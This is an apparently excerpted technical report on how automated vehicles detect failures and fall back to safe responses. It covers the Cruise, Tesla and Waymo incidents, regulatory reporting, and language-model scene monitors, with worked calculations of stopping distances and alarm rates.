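In the last three states, the car ends up parked with its hazard lights flashing, which is a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that this term overstates how safe such a stop is, because the stop only has to reduce the risk of a crash and another option may be safer.

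### The time budget

A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres and 30 / 6 = 5 seconds to stop. If it can see 100 metres ahead, it has 25 metres before it must start braking, which it covers in about 0.8 seconds. Perception, monitoring, choosing a response and the delay in the brakes must all fit into that time. The four checks that Argus requires before a takeover would take nearly twice as long.

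People also need longer than 0.8 seconds. Exponent, the engineering firm that analysed the crash for Cruise, drew on published measurements of drivers' reactions. Attentive drivers respond to an expected hazard in 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average, and to an unexpected one at night in about 2 to 3 seconds. The table applies these times to the same car, with a stationary obstacle 100 metres ahead:

| Time before braking starts | Distance covered by then | Speed at the obstacle |
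|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | 24 m | Stops just in time |
| 1.1 s | 33 m | 10 m/s |
| 1.6 s | 48 m | 17 m/s |
| 2 s | 60 m | 20 m/s |
| 3 s | 90 m | 28 m/s |

These are reaction times for people who are already driving. Someone taking over from an automated system may first have to notice the alert, look up and take hold of the wheel, and so will often need more time.

At this speed, a handover is therefore a poor response to an obstacle already in view. It suits problems the system can detect well in advance, such as approaching the end of its operational design domain. The system must keep driving safely until the driver has control. A late visibility alert, like those in the Tesla investigation, gives the driver too little time to deal with the problem.

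Slowing down early is the simplest way to gain time. At 21 m/s, the car needs only 37 metres to stop, so with the same 100 metres of visibility it has 3 seconds before it must brake. The car can slow down as soon as it detects fog, before it has detected any obstacle. Needless slowing is also usually much less harmful than a needless emergency stop, so a builder can set a lower alarm threshold for slowing.

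### Keeping an escape open

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reactive from proactive ways of preparing for problems. A reactive method switches to a fallback after detecting a problem. A proactive method plans for several possible futures and chooses a path that keeps a safe response available in each.

Suppose a car approaches a crosswalk at 15 m/s, and a parked van hides part of the pavement. Braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 19 metres to stop, plus 7.5 metres if its system takes half a second to react. A proactive planner can hold this speed until the car is about 26 metres from the crosswalk. The car then continues if the view is clear and brakes if it isn't. A reactive planner waits until a pedestrian appears. If the car is 15 metres away when that happens, it can't stop in time.

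Reactive and proactive methods can work together. According to Zheng and colleagues, engineers mostly handle faults inside the car reactively, while uncertainty about other road users increasingly requires proactive planning. Current methods for unfamiliar scenes rely heavily on testing and lack the formal guarantees that engineers can often give for physical hazards.

A fault can also rule out some responses. If a car loses half its braking power, its stopping distance from 30 m/s doubles to 150 metres. A fallback path planned for working brakes may then lead into an obstacle. For each kind of fault, the builder has to work out in advance the positions and speeds from which the damaged car can still stay safe.

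### The Connected Dependability Cage

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that links two perception monitors to several of these responses. The design extends the object-list check that Aslam's group at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany tried on a model car.

The first monitor, called the function monitor, applies that check to several neural networks, again only within a zone around the car. If one network's object list disagrees with the others, a voting component excludes that network and the car continues with the rest.

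The second is an anomaly monitor. Any of the networks may be wrong in an unfamiliar scene, so this monitor's alarm switches the car to a perception program that uses no machine learning. The program groups nearby lidar points and fits simple shapes to them, such as a rectangle for a vehicle and a cylinder for a pedestrian. The car then uses this cruder picture to either continue under restrictions or make a controlled stop.

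If the car can't resolve a problem itself, it alerts a remote control centre. An operator there can see the camera and lidar data, change the driving mode, order an emergency stop, drive the car remotely or send someone to it. An alarm from either monitor also starts a recording, which engineers can use to retrain the networks.

The researchers tested the monitors separately on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot, with one camera network and one lidar network:

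- **Function monitor:** They put a box with a picture of a car on it in the road. The camera network classified it as a truck, while the lidar network didn't identify a vehicle. When the box entered the zone, the monitor detected the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop.
- **Anomaly monitor:** A person lay down in the car's path. The monitor flagged the unusual posture, triggered an emergency stop and recorded the scene. After the researchers retrained the perception network on the recording, it recognised the person and the monitor raised no alarm.

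Both tests ended in an emergency stop, so they don't show that the milder responses work. With only two networks, a majority vote can't identify which one is wrong. Aslam and colleagues say they haven't yet validated the switch to the simpler perception program. They also describe the evaluation as qualitative and report no false-alarm or miss rates.

The retraining result is encouraging but narrow, because the second test repeated the recorded scene. Testing with a person in different clothes on another road would be harder. The monitor's silence is an improvement only if the planner now brakes for the person, and the researchers report only that the person was recognized. The simpler program may also have a weakness in this scene, since a person lying down may not fit a cylinder meant for someone standing.

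### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Koopman pieced together this sequence from the investigation that Cruise had commissioned:

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
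| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.41 | The car's collision checker predicts an impact |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants connect |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip puts the car into a degraded state |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

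Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian completely only if it had commanded braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was when she landed in its lane. The collision checker's warning came 0.37 seconds too late. To gain more time, the software would have had to respond to the first collision in the next lane, but it had not accounted for the possibility that the Nissan might hit her.

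The second movement had a different cause. Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly from where the impact had occurred, and it got this wrong:

1. The car's own body partly blocked the lidar's view of the pedestrian near the bumper, and the software's estimate of her position was inaccurate.
2. From that estimate, it classified the impact as a side collision.
3. This classification triggered a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop.
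4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map mislabelled the lane's edge. The software therefore rejected the car's position as a stopping place and moved the car forward.

The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. With a correct map, it would probably have stayed where it was despite misjudging the impact. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash, and the car had not been in a degraded state immediately beforehand. Cruise's five states covered malfunctions, so they gave no protection when a car with no malfunction misinterpreted the scene.

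The car stopped because of a check meant to detect mechanical faults. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion and made a wheel slip, which the software classified as a malfunction. Without this check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. It still took 3 seconds to stop, because the software was designed to slow the car gradually in this degraded state. Braking at 6 m/s² from 7.7 mph would have stopped it in about 0.6 seconds.

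One of the car's side cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has established where every vulnerable person is, including anyone who might be underneath. He also recommends waiting briefly for remote assistance. Cruise's remote assistants connected within 5 seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already moving. Koopman suggests that public criticism of robotaxis blocking streets may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the lane quickly.

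Because Cruise commissioned the investigation, Koopman advises readers to assume that it presents the company as favourably as possible. Its main finding is still damaging to Cruise, and the company's recall supports it. According to NHTSA, the recall covered 950 vehicles whose software could make them pull over after a collision when they should have stayed still.

### The San Francisco power cut

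Waiting for a remote assistant works only if one is available. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. With so many lights out, these requests came in a spike that created a backlog. Some cars waited longer for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo then paused its service in the area, instructed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in waves.

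Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day, 10 requests arrive each minute and hardly any car waits. If a power cut raises this to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach an assistant. A real queue would level off, because a waiting car makes no new requests, but by then much of the fleet could be standing in the road.

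This is a common-cause failure of the fallback. A builder who tests one car at a time would conclude that the assistants have plenty of spare capacity, because the test leaves out the condition that makes hundreds of cars request help at once. Stanford CIS, a legal research centre, also notes that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants may have had to move particular cars first. That is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

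Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It doesn't say how many cars stopped, how many requests they sent or how long they waited, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from the number of successful crossings.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Its solution is to send the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check from some crossings. Waymo could test the change by comparing the cars' own choices with the answers that assistants gave during the power cut. Where a car still needs to ask, it should ideally do so early enough to wait outside the junction.

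### Teslas stationary on freeways

Stopping in lane requires the fewest working parts in the car, but it relies on the drivers behind to stop in time. A truck travelling at 65 mph (29 m/s) that brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 105 metres to stop. If its driver takes 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, the total stopping distance is 163 to 192 metres.

Two Tesla drivers died in October 2025 after their cars stopped in live freeway lanes. The connection with driver assistance became public on 31 August 2026, and *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) summarised both cases two days later.

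The first crash happened on Interstate 4 in Florida on the evening of 6 October. According to FOX 35 Orlando's *1 dead after crash between 2 tractor trailers, Tesla on I-4*, two trucks were approaching a Tesla that had stopped in the centre lane. One changed lanes in time, but the other struck the back of the car and pushed it into the first truck. The Florida Highway Patrol did not know why the Tesla had stopped.

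The second happened shortly after 3 a.m. on 31 October, on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona. In *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, Lambert (2026) reports that a pickup truck hit the stationary car from behind in clear weather.

Electrek linked both crashes to reports that Tesla had filed with NHTSA. It matched the Florida crash by city, vehicle, month and time, which Tesla had left visible (*Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*). In both reports, Tesla lists driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as 0 mph. Tesla redacted the description of the crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area, calling this confidential business information. The public therefore can't tell whether the cars were using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving.

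The cause of each stop is also unknown. Electrek considers false braking the obvious suspect in Florida, but acknowledges that a medical emergency could also explain the stop, with the system holding the car in place after the driver became unresponsive. The engagement status shows that the system was active but not why the car stopped.

The two explanations call for different changes. If the cars braked for obstacles that weren't there, Tesla would need to reduce false alarms or require stronger evidence before stopping in a fast lane. If the drivers had become unresponsive, the cars would have needed a fallback that could reach the shoulder. Tesla told NHTSA that it has data from both cars, and the data may show which explanation is right.

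## Finding failures across the fleet

Some failures trigger no alarm in the car. Developers have to find these afterwards by searching data from many cars and by listening to people outside the company.

### Searching for failures that raised no alarm

A car's sensors produce far more data than the car can upload. It therefore keeps only the most recent readings in memory and saves a clip when triggered by an event such as hard braking, a monitor's alarm or a call to a remote assistant. A car that produces 1 gigabyte a second and drives ten hours a day would generate 36 terabytes daily. If it saved 30 seconds around each of 20 triggers, it would keep 600 gigabytes, or less than 2% of the total.

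A car that smoothly does the wrong thing sets off none of these triggers. Random sampling doesn't help much either, since a fleet that saves a random 1% of its driving has only an 11% chance of recording at least one of 12 such mistakes. A better trigger is a type of scene. For example, the fleet could save every encounter with a school bus, however smoothly the car drove, as long as perception recognises the bus.

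Silent running, often called shadow mode, tests new software on cars in service. The old software drives while the new version plans its own path from the same live sensor data, and the car records the moments when the two differ. If the new version would start moving near a stopped school bus while the old one waits, the recording shows whether the bus's lights were still flashing, and the new version's decision puts nobody at risk. But because the new version never controls the car, engineers can't see what would have happened next.

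Replay in simulation fills part of this gap. Engineers load a recording and let the new software control a simulated car, as Uber did after the Tempe crash. The result depends on how realistically the simulated road users react, and a replay tests only recorded situations.

Two software versions can differ thousands of times a day, which is too many cases for people to review. Developers therefore use offline models to grade the driving and pick out the worst clips. These models can be much larger than anything in the car because they don't have to run in real time, and they can use what happened later. If a bus retracts its stop arm ten seconds after the car drove off, the grader can infer that the car left too early. Waymo's December 2025 account of its AI describes a model of this kind, called the Critic. But a grader trained on the same data as the driving software may share its blind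 spots.

Reports from police, passengers, journalists and cameras on school buses are slow and patchy, but they don't depend on the company's software, so they can reveal a failure that every internal check has classified as normal driving. A company also needs consistent labels to count the failures it finds, and Tesla told NHTSA that it lacked them for some crashes.

### Safety performance indicators in UL 4600

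UL 4600 is a standard for evaluating autonomous products, first published in 2020 by the US safety organisation UL. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The argument depends on many claims and assumptions, some of which can turn out to be false after release.

A safety performance indicator ties a measurement and a threshold to one of these claims. When the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds as written, and the company has to find out why, even if nobody has been hurt. An indicator for school buses could look like this, with invented numbers:

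1. **Claim:** the cars pass a stopped school bus with active signals in fewer than 1 of 10,000 encounters.
2. **Measurement:** the number of such passes each week. Suppose the fleet meets 2,000 stopped school buses a week, so a fleet exactly at the limit would average 0.2 passes.
3. **Threshold:** two passes in the same week. For a fleet exactly at the limit, the chance of this is 1.8%.

As with an alarm in the car, a higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but detects problems later. A fleet at the limit would cause a false alarm about once in 57 weeks with a threshold of two, and about once in 17 years with a threshold of three. If a new software release made the cars ten times worse than the limit, the fleet's operator would detect it after an average of 1.7 weeks with a threshold of two and 3.1 weeks with a threshold of three.

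If perception fails to recognise a school bus, the car's logs contain neither the encounter nor the pass, so this indicator looks better than it should. The company needs to check the count against an independent source, such as the stop-arm cameras on many school buses.

### Disengagement counts and reporting rules

A disengagement is a moment when a safety driver takes control because of a technology failure or another concern. Companies that test automated cars in California must report their disengagements every year. According to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, cars with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles there between December 2024 and November 2025.

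Disengagement counts can help one company compare two versions of its software on the same routes, if its drivers follow the same instructions. They are a poor way to rank companies. A company that tells its drivers to step in at the first doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, even if its cars are safer, and a company that tests on quiet suburban roads will report fewer than one that tests downtown. The counts also exclude any mistake the safety driver doesn't notice, and a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel has no safety driver to disengage the software.

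Federal reporting rules focus on crashes. Under NHTSA's Standing General Order, companies must report a serious crash within five days if the automated system was in use during the 30 seconds before it. Less serious crashes of driverless cars go into monthly reports. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January. If the car had driven illegally past a school bus without touching anyone, the order would not have required a report.

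California added another source of information in 2026. Its new rules let police cite the company when a driverless car commits a moving violation (Rodriguez, 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations*). A California State Assembly background paper (2026) calls the changes the most significant since 2018 and lists the department's data-collection role among their main components.

The UN regulation on automated driving systems goes further than the US order. It requires a manufacturer to have a safety case and to monitor its vehicles in service to check that the case still holds. The manufacturer must notify the authorities of serious safety events, submit regular reports, and deal with the problems it finds. Some reportable events involve no crash. The regulation uses type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle before sale. US manufacturers instead certify their own vehicles,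 and NHTSA steps in when it suspects a defect.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

In the US, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars began breaking this rule more often in September 2025:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | A new software release reaches most cars |
| 22 September | First known case caused by the release |
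| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a fix on all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a school bus in Austin, Texas |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into the recall |

The investigation began with a media report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident in Atlanta on 22 September. The car came out of a side street and stopped beside the bus. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. The agency listed no reports from the manufacturer at that point. NHTSA considered earlier similar incidents very likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

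Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The feature had not caused this problem until the new release changed how the car predicts other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the path.

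So the car had detected the bus and was already yielding to it. According to the filing, the sensors worked fully throughout and no collisions occurred. A collision check alone would not have stopped this manoeuvre on a clear road. The filing doesn't mention Waymo's validation layer.

Waymo's own monitoring worked to some extent. It found a case on 22 September in which a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus. No police citation had pointed to that case. In October, engineers investigated a rise in the rate of such events and identified the cause. But by the time the fix reached every car, the release had been in wide use for about two months, and Waymo knew of 12 citations.

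The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reported that Waymo, in announcing the recall, said its recent fixes were sufficient and refused Texas authorities' request to suspend service around schools. By then the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents. Five of them, according to the trade publication The Robot Report, happened after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. Some of the five may have happened during the two weeks when Waymo was still rolling out the fix. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in a letter whether it had suspended service around schools and whether it planned a recall. The agency then sent a formal request for information on 3 December.

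### The wrong answer from a remote assistant

The best-documented case after the fix had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the case, which occurred in Austin on the clear morning of 12 January. A bus had stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. A Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

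The car then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it during the same stop.

The car responded cautiously and used its fallback as designed, but the human check failed. A fix that stops the software from trying to avoid blocking a bus can't prevent this failure. Engineers could have replayed the autumn recordings with the new software, seen every car wait correctly, and still missed the problem, because the error came from outside the software. Waymo could reduce the risk by requiring a second assistant to confirm any answer that contradicts what the car has detected, or by having the car wait until it detects that the stop arm has folded in.

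The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but the case shows why a field test should count the outcome, which here is any car passing a stopped school bus. A test that counted only cars that moved to avoid blocking a bus would have recorded the January incident as a success for the fix.

### The query of November 2026

In its new query, NHTSA is examining whether the recall fixed the problem and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system, a figure also reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That is fewer than the recall covered, perhaps because some of those cars have left the fleet. Most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix.

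Although most of the incidents came after the fix, they may have become less frequent, because the period after the fix was longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, whereas the period after it includes most of a school year. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 30 school weeks. Then 60% came after the fix, although the weekly rate fell by more than half. The real totals are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders can't do this calculation.

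Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A citation also requires someone to witness the violation and act on it, and Waymo's first known case did not lead to one. The number of passes per encounter would be much more informative, and Waymo is in the best position to publish it.

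### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

The freeway case went through three rounds of repair, the first two of which are covered in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars get information about closures and respond to them.

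On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction by driving between the cones. Having information about planned closures had evidently not been enough to prevent this. According to the filing, the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first is a planning error, since the car may have information about the closure and enter the lane anyway. The second is a perception error. The filing doesn't specify which error occurred in each of the seven events, so readers can't tell how much each part of the repair should have helped.

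Waymo restricted freeway driving again and filed a recall of 3,871 vehicles in June, which CBS News covered in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* and eWeek in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available for cars that entered a zone. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, nine days after the first cars received the update.

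The incursions resumed in the autumn. Citing the next recall documents, Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 10 November, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic across a freeway, and drove briefly onto the shoulder.

California then banned Waymo from its freeways, effective 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the DMV as calling the cars' repeated entries into active construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV noted that the entries had continued despite the corrective actions after May. Waymo replied that the incident near the construction site had involved no collision or injury. It also restricted its freeway driving in other markets while it evaluated its performance, according to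 Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

Two more recalls followed in late November, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo kept its cars off freeways as an interim remedy. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

The dates suggest that one condition often affects several cars. The 13 events in the June filing happened on only three days, and three of the autumn incidents happened together. The cars run the same software, so if one misreads a row of cones, the next will probably do the same. A company can therefore warn the whole fleet after the first car enters a closure. Seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May, and if some of them met the same closure, such a warning might have kept the later ones out.

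### Crash records and field tests

Rivers also cites Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in a statement about the school-bus recall that the cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Both figures come from the company, but they are consistent with the two cases, since neither case involved a reported collision.

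A good overall record is weak evidence of safety in a rare situation. Most of the miles behind it contain no stopped school bus or closed lane, so even a serious weakness there would barely change the total. The lack of collisions also doesn't show that the violations were harmless. After 12 passes without a collision, the risk could still be as high as 22% per pass, at 95% confidence. The real risk is almost certainly far lower, but 12 passes are too few to establish that. If a regulator waited for the crash record to change before acting, a child or a construction worker would have to be hit first.

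To test a repair, a company should count encounters with the situation the repair is for rather than freeway miles, because a car can drive thousands of miles without meeting a closure. By the rule of three, a claim that the cars enter fewer than 1% of closures requires about 300 closures with no entries. If several cars meet the same closure on the same night, their encounters should count as one, because their errors are not independent.

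California's ban will remain until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Meanwhile, the company plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. If the test cars meet five different closures a night, reaching 300 would take 60 nights. Each time the specialist has to steer away from the cones would count as a failure, and a relevant software change would restart the count.

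## Language models as monitors and as drivers

A car can detect every object around it correctly and still misunderstand the scene. Tesla's Autopilot has disengaged because of unlit traffic lights on the back of a truck, and Teslas have braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) calls these cases semantic anomalies, meaning unusual combinations of familiar things.

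Most of the monitors covered so far would have trouble with these cases. The lights on the truck are real traffic lights, so camera and lidar data can agree that they are there, and each part of the image looks familiar. A language model has a better chance of catching these cases because its training text covers what trucks carry and what billboards are for. Language models have also begun to drive vehicles, and those models need monitors too.

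### Checking a written description of the scene

The monitor that Elhafsi's team built repeats three steps twice a second:

1. An object detector lists what is in the camera image and where, for example "traffic light on a truck".
2. Software inserts this list into a fixed prompt that also describes the car's task.
3. A language model goes through the objects and concludes whether any of them could make the car behave unsafely.

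The researchers tested it on 69 short drives in the CARLA simulator. Some drives included a stop sign on a billboard, a truck carrying a traffic light, or an out-of-place object such as an elephant in the next lane. The car's simple planner stopped somewhere dangerous in each of these cases. For comparison, the researchers computed a Mahalanobis distance and SCOD, an uncertainty score for the object detector.

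| Monitor | Anomalies detected | False alarms on normal images |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% |
| Language model with perfect object lists | 100% | 8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% |

At two images a second, a 22% false-alarm rate means a false alarm about every 2.3 seconds. The rate was highest for ordinary traffic lights, at 46% of images. Many of these errors began in the object detector, which sometimes misidentified a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard.

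The scoring also favours the monitor, because an anomaly counted as detected if the monitor flagged at least one image while the anomaly was in view. In the drives with anomalies, the language model flagged 12% of normal images. A monitor that flagged 12% of images at random would be credited with detecting 72% of anomalies that stayed in view for ten images.

The language model can't replace the older monitors. When tested, it caught 9% of the object detector's own mistakes, while SCOD caught 80%. Both raised false alarms in more than 40% of cases.

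Another test of the method used a simulated robot arm that puts blocks into bowls. The language model flagged 86% of the extra objects chosen to resemble the blocks or bowls, but only 16% of those that looked quite different. The arm also failed about 30% of the time with no extra object on the table, often for no visible reason. A language model can recognise what would confuse a person, but different things can confuse a neural network.

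### A fast alarm and a slow decision

A language model that writes out its reasoning may take several seconds to answer. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) splits the work between a fast check and a slow one because of this delay.

The fast check resembles the distance scores on image features, but it uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text or image. The monitor compares the current scene's embedding, a, with the stored embedding of each normal scene, b:

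similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The monitor raises an alarm when the best match falls below a set limit. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), which applies the idea to ships, sets that limit at 0.7625. In a small test with edited images, its detector caught every hazard and raised false alarms on about 4% of normal images.

The alarm starts the slow check, in which a larger language model decides whether to continue or to use one of several fallbacks. Meanwhile, the planner must keep those fallbacks available. It plans a recovery path for each one and requires all the paths to be identical for as long as the model might take to decide, so that the robot can still carry out whichever option the model chooses.

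Suppose a car can either stop in its lane or leave at an exit 60 metres ahead, and the language model needs up to three seconds to choose between them. At 25 m/s, the car would cover 75 metres in that time and miss the exit. To keep both options open, the planner has to slow the car so that it averages 20 m/s or less over those three seconds.

Sinha's team tested the whole system in closed loop on a drone, so the alarms changed how it flew. In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the landing area the language model chose. A version that planned fallbacks but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of cases, and one that began planning only after the alarm succeeded in 15%. These figures don't measure whether the language model's decision was right. In a separate test with written scenes for an air taxi, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless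 ones.

The researchers also flew a real drone and measured the delays. The table adds how far a car would travel at 25 m/s in the same time:

| Step | Mean time | Distance at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection and small embedding model | 0.05 s | 1.3 m |
| GPT-3.5 with written reasoning | 3.1 s | 78 m |
| GPT-4 with written reasoning | 18.9 s | 472 m |

The simulated drone averaged about 2.5 m/s, a tenth of the car's speed in this example. Newer models may answer faster, but a car on a freeway leaves much less time for an answer.

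The driving experiments covered only detection, using CARLA scenes like those in the 2023 work. With perfect object lists and false alarms on 5% of normal images, the small embedding model caught 69% of anomalies. A model about 64 times larger caught 95% but took 0.32 seconds per embedding on the drone's computer. A third model, CLIP, which embeds the image directly, caught 86%. But when its stored scenes came only from other routes, its false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 57%, because it flagged unfamiliar streets as anomalies.

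### Later tests on driving scenes

More recent monitors often use a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text and so needs no separate list of objects. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) reports that such a model, when simply prompted, often misses critical anomalies and raises false alarms. The earlier CARLA tests support this, since yes-or-no prompting had low detection rates there. The paper proposes a more structured sequence of reasoning steps, and adds that large commercial models are too slow and expensive to use while driving.

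Compression can reduce the delay. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, compressed a seven-billion-parameter model so that each check took about half a second, roughly 50 times faster than before. But the compression format greatly affects detection, and with one called NF4 the model caught only 10.6% of anomalies. An engineer who compresses a monitor therefore has to measure again how many anomalies it misses, even if its answers still look sensible.

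As with the older anomaly monitors, an unusual scene does not always mean that the car is driving wrongly. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, therefore judge the car's action as well as the scene. Their monitor works in two stages:

1. A vision-language model watches a video that stops before the outcome and predicts what the car should do, such as continue or stop.
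2. A fixed rule compares this with how the car actually moved.

On 235 clips, this approach caught 77% of the wrong actions and raised false alarms on 12% of the right ones. A single-stage version that judged the video directly caught 54%, with false alarms on 7%. The improvement is promising, but the clips came from a video generator. The monitor also compares the prediction with movement that has already happened. To warn a car before it acts, the monitor would need to compare the prediction with the car's planned path instead.

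### Waymo's driving vision-language model

Waymo uses a vision-language model in the driving software itself. Waymo describes a large model with a fast part, which combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, and a slower part, the "Driving VLM", for rare and complex scenes. Waymo trained the Driving VLM using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned it on its own driving data.

Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lanes beside it might be clear, so a path around the fire would pass a collision check. The vision-language model can add a signal that prompts the car to take another route or turn around. The closed freeway lanes that Waymo's cars entered in 2026 require a similar judgement, since the space behind the cones can also be clear.

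Unlike in a system with a separate monitor, both parts send their output to a decoder that predicts other road users' behaviour and generates the car's path. A mistake by the vision-language model could therefore affect the path directly, and the car relies on its separate validation layer to catch a bad result. Waymo's full-size models are too large to run in a vehicle, so the company trains smaller ones to imitate them. Waymo gives no figures for how quickly the onboard version responds, how many hazards it misses or how often it causes a needless detour.

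### Predicting when a robot arm will fail

A vision-language-action model drives the vehicle itself or, more often, controls a robot arm. Such models can attempt tasks they weren't trained on, but according to *SAFE* (2025), their success rate falls from 80–90% on familiar tasks to 30–60% on new ones. A monitor trained on one task is of little use on new tasks, and an anomaly monitor might flag every new task as a failure.

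Researchers developed the main monitors for this problem on robot arms:

| Monitor | What it reads | Runs needed to build it | Controller in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Internal features | Successful and failed | Vision-language-action models |
| FAIL-Detect | Images, arm position and sometimes planned actions | Successful only | Smaller learned controllers |
| Sentinel | Planned actions and video | Successful only | Smaller learned controllers |

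SAFE passes features from the model's last layer to a small network, which outputs a number between 0 and 1 at each step. One version of SAFE adds these numbers up over the run. If a normal step adds 0.05, the total is 1.5 after 30 steps. If the arm then drops a pot and each later step adds 0.8, the total crosses an alarm threshold of 3 after two more steps. In practice the threshold changes during a run, and SAFE sets it by conformal calibration on successful runs.

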